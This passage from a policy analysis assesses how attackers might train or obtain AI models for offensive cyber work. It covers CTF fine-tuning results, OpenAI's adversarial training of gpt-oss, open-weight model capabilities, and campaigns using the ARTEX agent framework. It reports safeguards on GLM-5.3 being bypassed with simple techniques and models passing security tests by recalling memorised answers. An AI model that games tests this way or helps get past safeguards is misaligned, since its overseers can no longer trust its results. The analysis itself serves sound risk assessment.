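Supervised fine-tuning can improve a model's security skills without RL. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*. They had two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempt hundreds of public CTF challenges and kept 486 successful attempts. They then trained three Qwen3 models of different sizes to imitate those attempts.

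Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber-Zero*, avoided running challenges altogether by using language models to reconstruct, from players' published solutions, what a solver would have typed and seen. They report gains of up to 13.1 percentage points. For both projects, the table gives the share of tasks that the largest model, Qwen3-32B, solved in a single attempt.

| Test | Untrained | 486 real attempts | 9,464 reconstructed attempts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
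|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (school level) | 60.0% | 83.5% | 82.4% | 86.8% |
| NYU CTF Bench (university level) | 4.7% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| Cybench (professional level) | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |
| All tasks | 20.3% | 31.9% | 33.4% | 39.0% |

Training on the 486 real attempts produced almost as much improvement as training on nearly twenty times as many reconstructed ones. The smaller models gained less from the real attempts, with the 14-billion-parameter model improving by 7.1 points and the 8-billion-parameter model by 4.7.

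Most of the extra tasks that the model solved after training were school-level challenges, which made up the easiest test. It still failed nearly nine in ten university-level challenges and more than eight in ten professional ones. The Cybench result is also based on only 40 tasks.

The 32-billion-parameter model trained on real attempts slightly outscored both of the models it had imitated, DeepSeek-V3 (30.3% overall) and Qwen3-Coder (24.5%). A model can surpass its teachers in this way because it is trained only on their successful attempts. When those attempts were collected, the teachers also had published hints for some of the challenges, which let them solve some that they would otherwise have failed. The lead over DeepSeek-V3 was 1.6 points, which is too small to show how far a model can surpass its teachers through imitation.

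These results matter for any proposal to restrict RL frameworks, because even if the frameworks were hard to get, people could still use supervised fine-tuning to make a better security model if they had good examples to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning does not need rollouts during training, a generator and trainer that stay in sync, or a scoring program that runs at every step. It uses ordinary training software, which businesses and students need for many other purposes.

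Zhuo and colleagues also made such examples easier to collect. Their software used a language model to prepare 658 public challenges for automatic use, and 98% of them passed the team's checks in repeated runs. One of the authors had found that preparing a challenge by hand could take an hour. The software saves a lot of time, but each challenge is an isolated exercise that somebody had already written, and the software doesn't build realistic networks. Zhuo and colleagues warn that their work lowers the technical barrier to training capable security agents.

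Other teams had much less success with imitation. Kong and colleagues found that it added nothing in their experiment, and Wallace and colleagues found the same with gpt-oss. The difference may come from the examples, the training settings or the starting model. Researchers who propose an RL method also have little incentive to spend weeks improving the supervised method they compare it against, so their comparison may make imitation look weaker than it is.

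He and colleagues survey xOffense, which combines a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B with software that divides the work among several agents. It scored 72.7% on AutoPenBench, three times the score of the RL-trained 8-billion-parameter model. The two teams may have run the test differently, but a gap of nearly 50 points suggests that a larger model and better surrounding software can matter more than the choice between RL and imitation.

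### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

All the trained models discussed so far were small or medium-sized, and most started from a low score. Before releasing a stronger model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a well-funded and skilled attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues trained the larger version, which has about 120 billion parameters, with the same RL software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget but do not say how much of that budget they used.

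The team trained the model on 264 CTF challenges, including school and university ones, on subjects from cryptography to flaws in web applications. The model could use a command line, common security programs and a web browser. Because many solutions are online, the team blocked every website it could find that contained them. It kept the professional-level challenges and five small cyber ranges for the final test. It rated four of the ranges easy and expected a security professional to solve all five.

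Training barely improved gpt-oss's performance. Its score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. OpenAI's o3, a closed model released a few months earlier, matched or beat every version of gpt-oss on every security test. On the cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless the team gave it hints.

The team also tried two alternatives to RL. They trained gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by a predecessor of o3, and they had it propose several actions at each step and pick the best one. Neither method added more than four percentage points, and neither would have brought gpt-oss level with o3.

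Repeated attempts would eventually have helped if one success was enough. To estimate how many the model would need, the team adjusted the usual pass@k formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

When α is 1, the attempts are independent and the formula is the same as before. When α is lower, extra attempts help less, because a model that has failed a task once often fails it again for the same reason. For example, a hypothetical model with a 20% success rate on a single attempt would reach 75% after seven independent attempts, but would need about 367 with α at 0.31. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need the same number of attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges.

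OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the trained model had not reached the company's "High" level of cyber risk, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI uses that level for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

### Why the training added so little

Wallace and colleagues explain that the same approach had worked much better in biology, mainly because the model stopped refusing and made good use of a web browser. Neither change helped in security. The released gpt-oss had never refused the security tests, so removing its refusals could not raise its score. In 74% of cases, the trained model did not try to use the browser, and it found useful information there only 4% of the time.

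Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It spent too long on slow commands, misused its tools, overlooked hints, and gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so a little more practice on CTFs was unlikely to fix these weaknesses.

This may explain why RL helped the smaller models more. The Llama model that Muzsai and colleagues trained had not learned to run its code before answering, so even a short run of RL on simple puzzles could improve it considerably. gpt-oss already did this and had learned many other habits. Further training on ordinary security exercises may improve an open-weight model less if its developer has already trained it well as a general agent.

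The result is still weaker evidence against RL than it first appears. The training set was small and, as the team acknowledges, contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The software around the model was also simple. Other researchers had already got better results by dividing work among several agents, but Wallace and colleagues did not combine that approach with their training.

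The cyber ranges were also too hard to show a modest improvement, because a model that goes from completing one-fifth of an attack to completing half of it still scores zero. The team trained the model only on CTFs, so it never practised the long sequences of actions that a range requires. RL could have improved its performance on those sequences only if it had completed some of them by chance, which gpt-oss apparently could not do without hints.

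Some open-weight models can now do that. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the UK AI Security Institute's corporate range, which is a high enough rate for RL to work with. An attacker with Kimi K3 and a good set of practice networks would therefore have successful attempts to train on, which Wallace and colleagues lacked. But Kimi K3 has had much more training than gpt-oss, so its developer may already have captured many of the easier gains. The 2025 experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

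OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because a bad result would have made the model harder to release. It published more detail than most developers do, but nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment with its internal RL software. The safest conclusion is therefore only that, in mid-2025, an expert team with excellent tools and a few hundred exercises could not turn a good open-weight model into one that matched o3 at security.

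### Training on flaws in real software

By 2026, researchers were training models on flaws in real programs as well as on exercises. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a paper on a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes using RL to teach agents to reproduce known vulnerabilities. The agent receives a program and a particular bug, and must produce an input that triggers it. The paper calls this a foundational skill for attack. Defenders also do this routinely to confirm that a reported bug is real before they fix it.

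A person who downloads an open-weight model trained on security tasks gets the benefit of that training without running any RL. As developers include more security tasks in training these models, other people have less reason to do the same work themselves.

Academic researchers are also training models for security tasks. *Mastermind* (2026) uses a form of GRPO to train a planner model, which directs a second model that the researchers leave unchanged. Its tasks come from CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. This could suit someone who can afford to train a small planner but not the large model that carries out its instructions.

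*Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares several models before and after further training on CyberGym and on sets of CTFs. Before the further training, the model tested on CyberGym submitted one candidate after another and used the results to guide its search. Afterward, it reached correct solutions with fewer submissions. Such a gain in reliability would matter most to an attacker who can't risk many failures.

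The same paper found that training a model for programming does not reliably improve its performance on CTFs. Depending on the training data, the effect ranged from a large decline to a clear improvement. A person who trains a model only on programming tasks, using a free framework and free environments, therefore can't count on making it better at hacking. This shortcut would otherwise be the easiest, because programming data is far more plentiful than security data.

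Reproducing a known flaw is also easier than finding a new one. He and colleagues cite an early experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a small set of real vulnerabilities when given their public descriptions, but only 7% without them. They also cite CyberGym-E2E, a 2026 test in which an agent has to find a flaw, demonstrate it and repair it. The best result was 7.6%, compared with 82.3% when the agent only had to write the repair. A model that has practised with descriptions may therefore still be unable to find new flaws, which is the ability attackers would value most. But known flaws are also useful to attackers, because many organisations are slow to install repairs.

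### How much the published gains are worth

Some apparent gains in security tests come from memorized answers. In a comparison described by He and colleagues, the same agent was tested on old CTF challenges and in live competitions. In 71 cases, the agent had recalled a flag from its training data instead of solving the challenge. Without those cases, its average success rate was 29% lower. Further training on public solutions could make this problem worse. The newly generated tasks that Muzsai and Normann and their colleagues used largely avoid it, and Zhuo and colleagues removed three challenges that also appeared in their tests.

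The published record is also incomplete. Research teams have little reason to write up failed attempts to train a security model, so the average published gain is probably higher than the average real one. Muzsai and colleagues did report all three versions of their training, including the one that barely improved results on picoCTF. The papers may also miss some successes, because a criminal group that trained a useful model would not publish its results.

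In their survey, He and colleagues are more optimistic about RL than these experiments justify. They write that it lets agents discover attack strategies that people have not documented. This is possible in principle, since RL rewards any approach that works, but *Pentest-R1*, one of their main examples of RL training, reports success rates and the amount of text used, not new strategies. They also write that RL is difficult because successful attacks are rare during training and resetting the target system after every attempt is resource-intensive. They have better support for their finding that the gains of specialised systems are mostly confined to narrow kinds of task.

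The 2025 papers compared their models with leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, but these comparisons are already out of date. In 2025, every model that OpenAI tested scored zero without hints on ranges much smaller than the UK AI Security Institute's corporate range. Claude Mythos Preview has since completed that range and solved most of the institute's expert-level tasks. A small model trained with RL to match Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore far behind the best models of late 2026.

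The result from Normann and colleagues is the most convincing, because they compared their specialised model with Claude Opus 4.7, a leading model from 2026. Their model came within seven points of Claude on a single skill, was faster, and cost far less to run. But Claude could already do the task every time, so training only gave the small model's users a cheap and private way to use a narrow ability that was already available.

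The third premise is true only in a narrow sense. A person with one or two rented chips can make a small model much better at a specific security task, though imitation may provide most of the gain. No model in these experiments completed an attack on a whole network that its starting model could not. The one team with the money and expertise to attempt something more ambitious found almost no improvement, although a stronger starting model and more realistic practice might change that. For now, RL at an affordable scale is most useful to someone who wants to repeat the same task many times, cheaply and without depending on another company's service.

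## How attackers obtain capable models

The fourth premise is that attackers would rather train a model than use one that someone else trained. They could instead download an open-weight model, misuse a hosted one, steal one, or build better software around an ordinary one. Training makes sense only if it offers something that none of these alternatives does.

### Downloading an open-weight model

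An open-weight model is free to obtain, and nobody can monitor how its user runs it. Its main drawback is that the strongest models are closed. In July 2026, AISI measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, using Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow security tasks. AISI graded 18 of the tasks as suited to technical non-experts, 25 to apprentices, 19 to practitioners and 8 to experts.

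| Open-weight model | Closed model with a similar score | Delay | Cost per task, open and closed | Cost of one long attack attempt, open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 and $15.17 | $46 and $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 and $12.50 | $1.19 and $85 |

The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time. The last column is the price of processing 100 million tokens on a cyber range. These are the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

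AISI ran each model ten times on the 32-step corporate range. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the results from the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked a security skill or could not sustain a long plan. AISI did not adapt its set-up to the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

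The delay had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's security skills to be similar to those of Opus 4.6. AISI cautioned against using its result to predict whether open models would soon match the much larger advance made by Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April.

### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

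When CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. TechInformed reports that ExploitBench gives credit for 16 kinds of progress and that Kimi K3 never reached the last one, full control of the program, so its score does not mean that it produced exploits for a third of the flaws. On the corporate range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5.

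The assessment was preliminary, and its estimate of Kimi K3's overall security ability rests on ExploitBench alone because the way the model was hosted limited which tests the two institutes could run. They also tested the US models with safeguards switched off, so these scores overstate the gap between what an attacker could get from Kimi K3 and from a public account with a US company.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August and published its weights later that month. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) compares it with Mythos Preview in tests at Anthropic. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers distrust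 open ones, but CAISI, which has no competing product, reached a similar view. The US institute behind CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for security tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading US systems (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*).

GLM-5.3 did worse in longer attacks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Irregular also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its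 memory of the original code. Success on this test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would find flaws in code it had never seen.

Z.ai's account of how it made GLM-5.3 matters even more for the fourth premise. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the company kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and expanded the post-training with more environments, tasks and computing. According to the article, the model's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On another test of exploit writing, the number of tasks it completed within a two-hour budget rose from 29 to 105.

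Z.ai reported these figures itself, but the results from Fasano and colleagues support them, since GLM-5.2 had not produced any complete exploits in the government tests. This is much better evidence than OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment that further training can make a good open-weight model more dangerous. The weights of GLM-5.2 and Z.ai's training framework, slime, were already public, but an outsider would still have needed the environments and computing power to do the same.

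An attacker who started such a project in June, when GLM-5.2 came out, would have had about ten weeks before Z.ai released a better model for free. The insurance company in the earlier budget needed nine months of an engineer's time just for environments and supervision. An ambitious private project therefore has to improve its starting model by more than the public models improve during the work. The attacker could reuse the environments on a newer model, but would have to pay for the chips again.

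### Misusing a hosted model

An attacker who uses a hosted model needs no chips of their own, and the model may be more capable than any they could download. However, the provider can see what the attacker does and share that information. Developers also withhold some of their strongest models. Anthropic, for example, made Mythos Preview available only to selected defenders.

Safeguards add to the inconvenience for attackers. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but the same techniques did not work on the protected Claude models they tried. Anthropic ran these tests, which included its own models and covered only the techniques its team chose.

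Attackers sometimes succeed in using commercial AI models. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes a group that used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems after breaking in. It also describes a firm of about ten people that sold hacking software to at least four groups for $44,500 to $74,000. During an attack on a Western think tank, the firm consulted ChatGPT about decrypting stolen messages. Researchers learned of this because the firm had left thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive.

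### Stealing or copying a model

Stealing the weights of a closed model would give an attacker its full ability without the provider's monitoring, but the attacker would have to break into a company with strong reasons to guard them. HuffPost Greece's *CrowdStrike* reports that the security company CrowdStrike saw governments and criminals attack the technology sector more than any other in the year to March 2026. This does not show that anyone has stolen a leading model's weights.

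A thief would also have to run the model, which can be expensive. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill the memory of about 18 H100 chips. Renting those chips would cost $45 to $54 an hour at the prices assumed earlier, or more than $32,000 a month. In the NDTV report, researchers at the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 said they had not recorded an attack using Kimi K3 and thought it cost too much for hackers to run. A state could afford it, but many criminal groups would find the expense hard to justify.

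Distillation, or training another model to imitate a closed model's answers, is easier than stealing the closed model's weights. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits, since Anthropic blocks advanced attack requests and Fable's answers would contain few examples to learn from. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, doubts that distillation accounts for Kimi K3's performance, according to Lawfare. If The Decoder is right, distillation is a poor route for attackers because it leaves out the skills they want most, and they would still have to train a model.

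### Building better software around an ordinary model

The best-documented attacks of late 2026 relied on this approach. ARTEX is an open-source program that connects a language model to hacking tools, keeps a shared record of what its agents find, and divides an intrusion into tasks. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that users supply their own model, which can come from Anthropic, OpenAI or any service with a compatible interface.

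On 17 October, a China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX, mostly with a DeepSeek model. Over 11 days it attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and US semiconductor firms. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that about 140 were compromised, though CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers had got into some of them. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers went on to act inside nine organisations.

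A human operator still directed the work, giving instructions in Chinese at decision points and in one case supplying the agent with a stolen 2022 copy of a Greek government directory. ARTEX mainly added speed. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a person can type up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the agents tried new routes when one failed, but their techniques were familiar. CrowdStrike concluded that the combination lets "small teams" attack many targets at once, as quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*.

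The model was also cheap to use. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the rate AISI gives for DeepSeek V4-Pro, that would cost about $17, compared with about $1,190 for Claude Opus 4.5. If the agents had read as many tokens for each of the 200 targets, the total cost with DeepSeek would have been around $3,300. These estimates assume that the group used V4-Pro or a similarly priced model, and that the group's mix of tokens resembled AISI's. Even if the actual cost was ten times higher, the group would have saved little by training a cheaper model.

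Other groups work similarly. Microsoft found that Storm-0940, another group with links to China, used ARTEX in an attack on ConnectWise's cloud backup service. It also found that the group gained privileged cloud access in under three hours in several cases. Google's threat researchers have seen several groups, including extortionists, use ARTEX since late August. They have also found attackers using HexStrike AI, which connects models to more than 150 security tools. One of the researchers said there was no evidence so far of hacking without any human involvement.

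Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a slower campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand and waited two weeks before installing an agent based on CyberStrikeAI, another open-source program. The agent took three to four days to gain control of administrator accounts for the whole network.

Software like this also stays useful longer than a specially trained model. When a stronger model comes out, the operator of ARTEX can switch to it with little extra work, whereas the owner of a trained model has to train again or fall behind. However, attack software can leave recognisable traces, and CrowdStrike has published signs of ARTEX for defenders to look for.

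### Why private training would be hard to detect

In all of these cases, the attackers used models that someone else had trained. This suggests that attackers find such models sufficient, but it doesn't rule out that some train their own in private.

Investigators mostly see what happens on a victim's network and any scripts or transcripts the attacker leaves exposed. Training happens elsewhere, perhaps months earlier, on rented or private chips. If the attacker starts with a DeepSeek model, the trained version may write the same kinds of commands as the original. TeamT5 could not always identify which model a group had used. CrowdStrike could not identify the second of Vapor Panda's two models, even with transcripts from the group's agents. Noticing that someone had modified a familiar model would be even harder.

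NDTV also reports that hackers like DeepSeek's models partly because they can customise them, which could mean anything from writing new instructions to training the models further. A hosted training service would be better placed than the security companies to notice an attacker's training run, because the customer's tasks and scoring pass through its systems.

Public reporting is therefore likely to miss private training, particularly by an intelligence service. It is better evidence about attackers who want to reach many victims quickly, because their campaigns are hard to hide. An ordinary model with good software has been enough for these attackers.

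### The dispute over how much harm open models have done

The fourth premise also depends on how useful the available models are in real attacks, which is disputed. The most prominent sceptic has been Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects. In April, he conceded in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open model as capable as Mythos would raise more serious concerns than earlier open models had.

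In a post from 6 October (dated in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that there was little public evidence of much change. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would look like existing trends speeding up.

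This became harder to defend in the following weeks, when a wave of serious vulnerabilities came to light in widely used software. People began calling it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by his earlier view but wrote that he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He accepted that "fine" was too mild a word for a period when companies were forced to make expensive changes to how they maintain software. He also quoted people whose warnings he thought exaggerated, including the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster".

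Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, gave the open model GLM-5.3 the public record of recent changes to the Firefox browser's code, including security fixes that had not yet reached users. The Russian site iXBT reports in *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) that the model built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each took 12 to 48 hours, and the cost was about $1,000. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed the flaw on 27 October after Epoch reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch spent about $100,000.

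Lambert points out that the exploit is only one of several steps, since an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. But many criminals already know how to do that, and a cheap exploit may be the only part they lack. The Chrome result suggests that well-defended software still resisted attack, at least by this model on this budget.

Those who expect worse emphasise how hard it is to withdraw a released model. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the capabilities available to malicious actors, though defenders benefit too. The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that most proposed defences assume that developers can deny dangerous people access, which is impossible once the weights are published. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the Five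 Eyes intelligence partners, including the United States and Britain, had accepted by June that they could no longer limit these abilities to well-meaning users.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. A surge in reported vulnerabilities may be good news if defenders are finding them first. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 helped security teams find 2,436 flaws in open-source projects, and Anthropic says Mythos helped defenders find more than 10,000. The number of attacks is a more direct measure of harm. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks involving AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month ended. Some of that increase may come from investigators learning what to look for.

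The Vapor Panda campaign began 11 days after Lambert's first post and is the clearest case of serious harm involving an open-weight model. But the group used DeepSeek, so the campaign is not evidence about models as strong as Mythos. It also used a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify, and ARTEX would have worked with other models, so the group might have done much of the same damage without DeepSeek. Lambert seems right that no catastrophe had followed by the end of October. Two months is too short to rule one out, though, because it takes time for attackers to adopt a new model and for investigators to trace how they used it.

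### When training would still pay

The table compares the routes on the evidence above. A "long attempt" is a range run of 100 million tokens.

| Route | Cost | Delay | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download an open-weight model | Free to obtain; about $1 to $46 per long attempt | Four to seven months behind the best closed models | Low on the attacker's own chips |
| Misuse a hosted model | About $85 per long attempt | Little, though developers withhold some models | The provider can watch, ban and report the user |
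| Steal a closed model | A major intrusion, then chips to run the model | However long the intrusion takes | High if the company notices |
| Add better software | Free copies, or a few weeks of work | Days to weeks | Defenders can look for its traces |
| Train a model | Hundreds of dollars for a small experiment, over $1 million for a large project | Weeks to many months | Low on private chips, higher with a hosted service |

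Training makes most sense for an attacker who wants a narrow ability that no public model has. For example, general models might give little useful information about attacking an unusual industrial controller. To train a model for this, the attacker would need access to the controller, or a good copy of it, to build the training environment, and a starting model that sometimes succeeded at the task. An intelligence service might have both, but a criminal group would usually find it easier to choose another target.

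Attackers don't need to train a model to hide their work from a provider, because they can run an existing open-weight model on private machines. Training adds secrecy only about what the model can do, since defenders can test a public model but not one they have never seen. That added secrecy could matter to a state preparing for a conflict.

Lower running cost is a weaker reason to train a model than it once seemed. The small model that Normann and colleagues trained for one skill cost 83 times less per success than Claude Opus 4.7. But DeepSeek V4-Pro, with no special training, was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on the tasks that both solved reliably. The two ratios come from different tasks, so they can't be compared exactly, but an attacker who can use DeepSeek would save far less by training a model than one whose only alternative was Claude. A tiny model that runs on an ordinary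 computer could still be useful where an attacker can't connect to a larger one.

The fourth premise would become much stronger if developers stopped publishing capable models. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had released its latest flagship model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the attack skills of theirs. If other developers do the same, attackers who want more capability than existing models offer will have a stronger reason to train their own. The effect would take time to appear, because copies of GLM-5.3 will remain available.

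## Restricting the training software

If developers stop publishing their strongest models, more attackers will have a reason to train their own, and governments may then try to keep the training software from them. The argument's fifth premise is that such a restriction would work. For libraries such as verl and TRL, its success depends on who would have to obey it and how long it would delay everyone else.

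### Whom a restriction would bind

A government could ban the publication of RL frameworks, which would bind maintainers and websites within the country. The United States would have the most leverage, because GitHub and PyPI are American, and frameworks would be harder to find and install without them. But Chinese organisations maintain several of the main frameworks and could move their code to a Chinese site. Users would also keep what they had already downloaded. A full copy of a GitHub project normally includes its whole history, so any user with one could republish it.

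An export control would bind people who send the software abroad, but it would not stop criminals from using it at home or a foreign attacker from downloading a framework from a third country. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Software that people freely copy from one another has no obvious chokepoint.

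Maintainers could change the licence to forbid offensive use. Users who worry about being sued, mainly companies and universities, would comply, but criminals who already break hacking laws would ignore the change. Most of the leading frameworks use the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants permission irrevocably, so the new condition would apply only to later versions. Security firms, whose clients pay them to attack networks, would also be unsure whether the licence allowed their work.

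Maintainers could also withhold new features. This needs no law, but it binds only the maintainers who agree to it. Outsiders already contribute most new methods to verl, for example, so someone else would probably add a small feature the maintainers withheld. Withholding would work better for software that few outsiders could write and test, such as systems for coordinating thousands of chips. Several large developers already keep such systems private.

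Any compulsory restriction would also have to define the software it covers. A narrow definition, limited to the RL calculations, would cover code that a competent programmer could quickly replace. A broad one would cover general-purpose programs such as vLLM, which companies also use to serve chatbots to their customers. TRL is hard to classify under either definition, because people also use it for training without RL.

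### What American law allows

US export rules mostly exclude software that is already public. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, unclassified software counts as published once people can obtain it and pass it on without restriction. Posting it on a website open to the public is enough. A framework on GitHub qualifies, so the Commerce Department, which runs these controls, currently has no basis for requiring an export licence for it.

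Because the exclusion is a regulation and already has exceptions, Commerce could try to add one for RL frameworks. The existing exceptions keep controls on some published encryption software and on files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. But the gun files are ready to produce a weapon, while a framework produces nothing until someone adds a model, tasks and chips.

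The department can also restrict a single company by letter. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access to two of its models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the letter relied partly on a power over items already "subject to" the export rules. That power would not cover published software, which is outside those rules. An unreleased framework would be easier to control, so the government's best opportunity to act is before publication.

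A restriction on publishing source code could also violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In the best-known case, which began in 1995, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. In May 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled two to one in his favour. RCFP, a press-freedom organisation, reported that Judge Betty Fletcher compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations. She objected that officials could delay publication indefinitely without clear criteria. They could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication conflicted with national security or foreign policy, a standard the panel considered "little better than no constraint at all", according to Internet Library, a guide to internet law.

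The other judge in the majority, Myron Bright, was less certain. In his short opinion, reproduced in IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, he agreed that source code lets programmers communicate but accepted the dissenting judge's point that it also controls computers, a function he thought the First Amendment did not protect.

The Ninth Circuit panel opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), which people often cite as having established that code is speech, lasted less than five months. The court withdrew it on 30 September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then announced that it would loosen the export rules, and the rehearing never took place. A lower court dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. In a similar case, *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held in 2000 that the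 First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules violated the amendment.

The courts therefore did not decide how far a government may restrict the publication of code because of what the code does. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that the debates after the encryption lawsuits settled that governments can control intangible code. That is right about private transfers, but it does not follow that governments can stop someone from publishing code.

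RL frameworks have a fairly strong claim to First Amendment protection, because researchers publish them alongside papers for other people to read, criticise and modify. The claim is weaker for model weights, which are numbers that nobody reads as text. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the legal status of weights unclear. A licensing rule with deadlines, precise criteria and quick appeal to a court would answer Fletcher's main objection. It would still probably lead to a lawsuit, and a judge could suspend the rule until the suit ended.

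### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

None of the main proposals from these two years names RL training software. In the United States, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block models. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the more ambitious Ban Superintelligence Act would require developers to get permission to work on "advanced" AI. The act might restrict what a company does with a framework, but it would not ban downloading one. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) explains that the export rule Commerce issued in November 2026 mainly covers chips and remote access to them.

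The closest thing to a proposal is China's draft export controls of October 2026, which cover source code and "training optimisation" for very large models, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). But the official announcement, reproduced in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, so the controls would not cover the current versions of verl and slime.

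Since nobody has proposed a specific text, the best evidence about a restriction on RL software comes from earlier attempts to control other kinds.

### Export controls on cryptography

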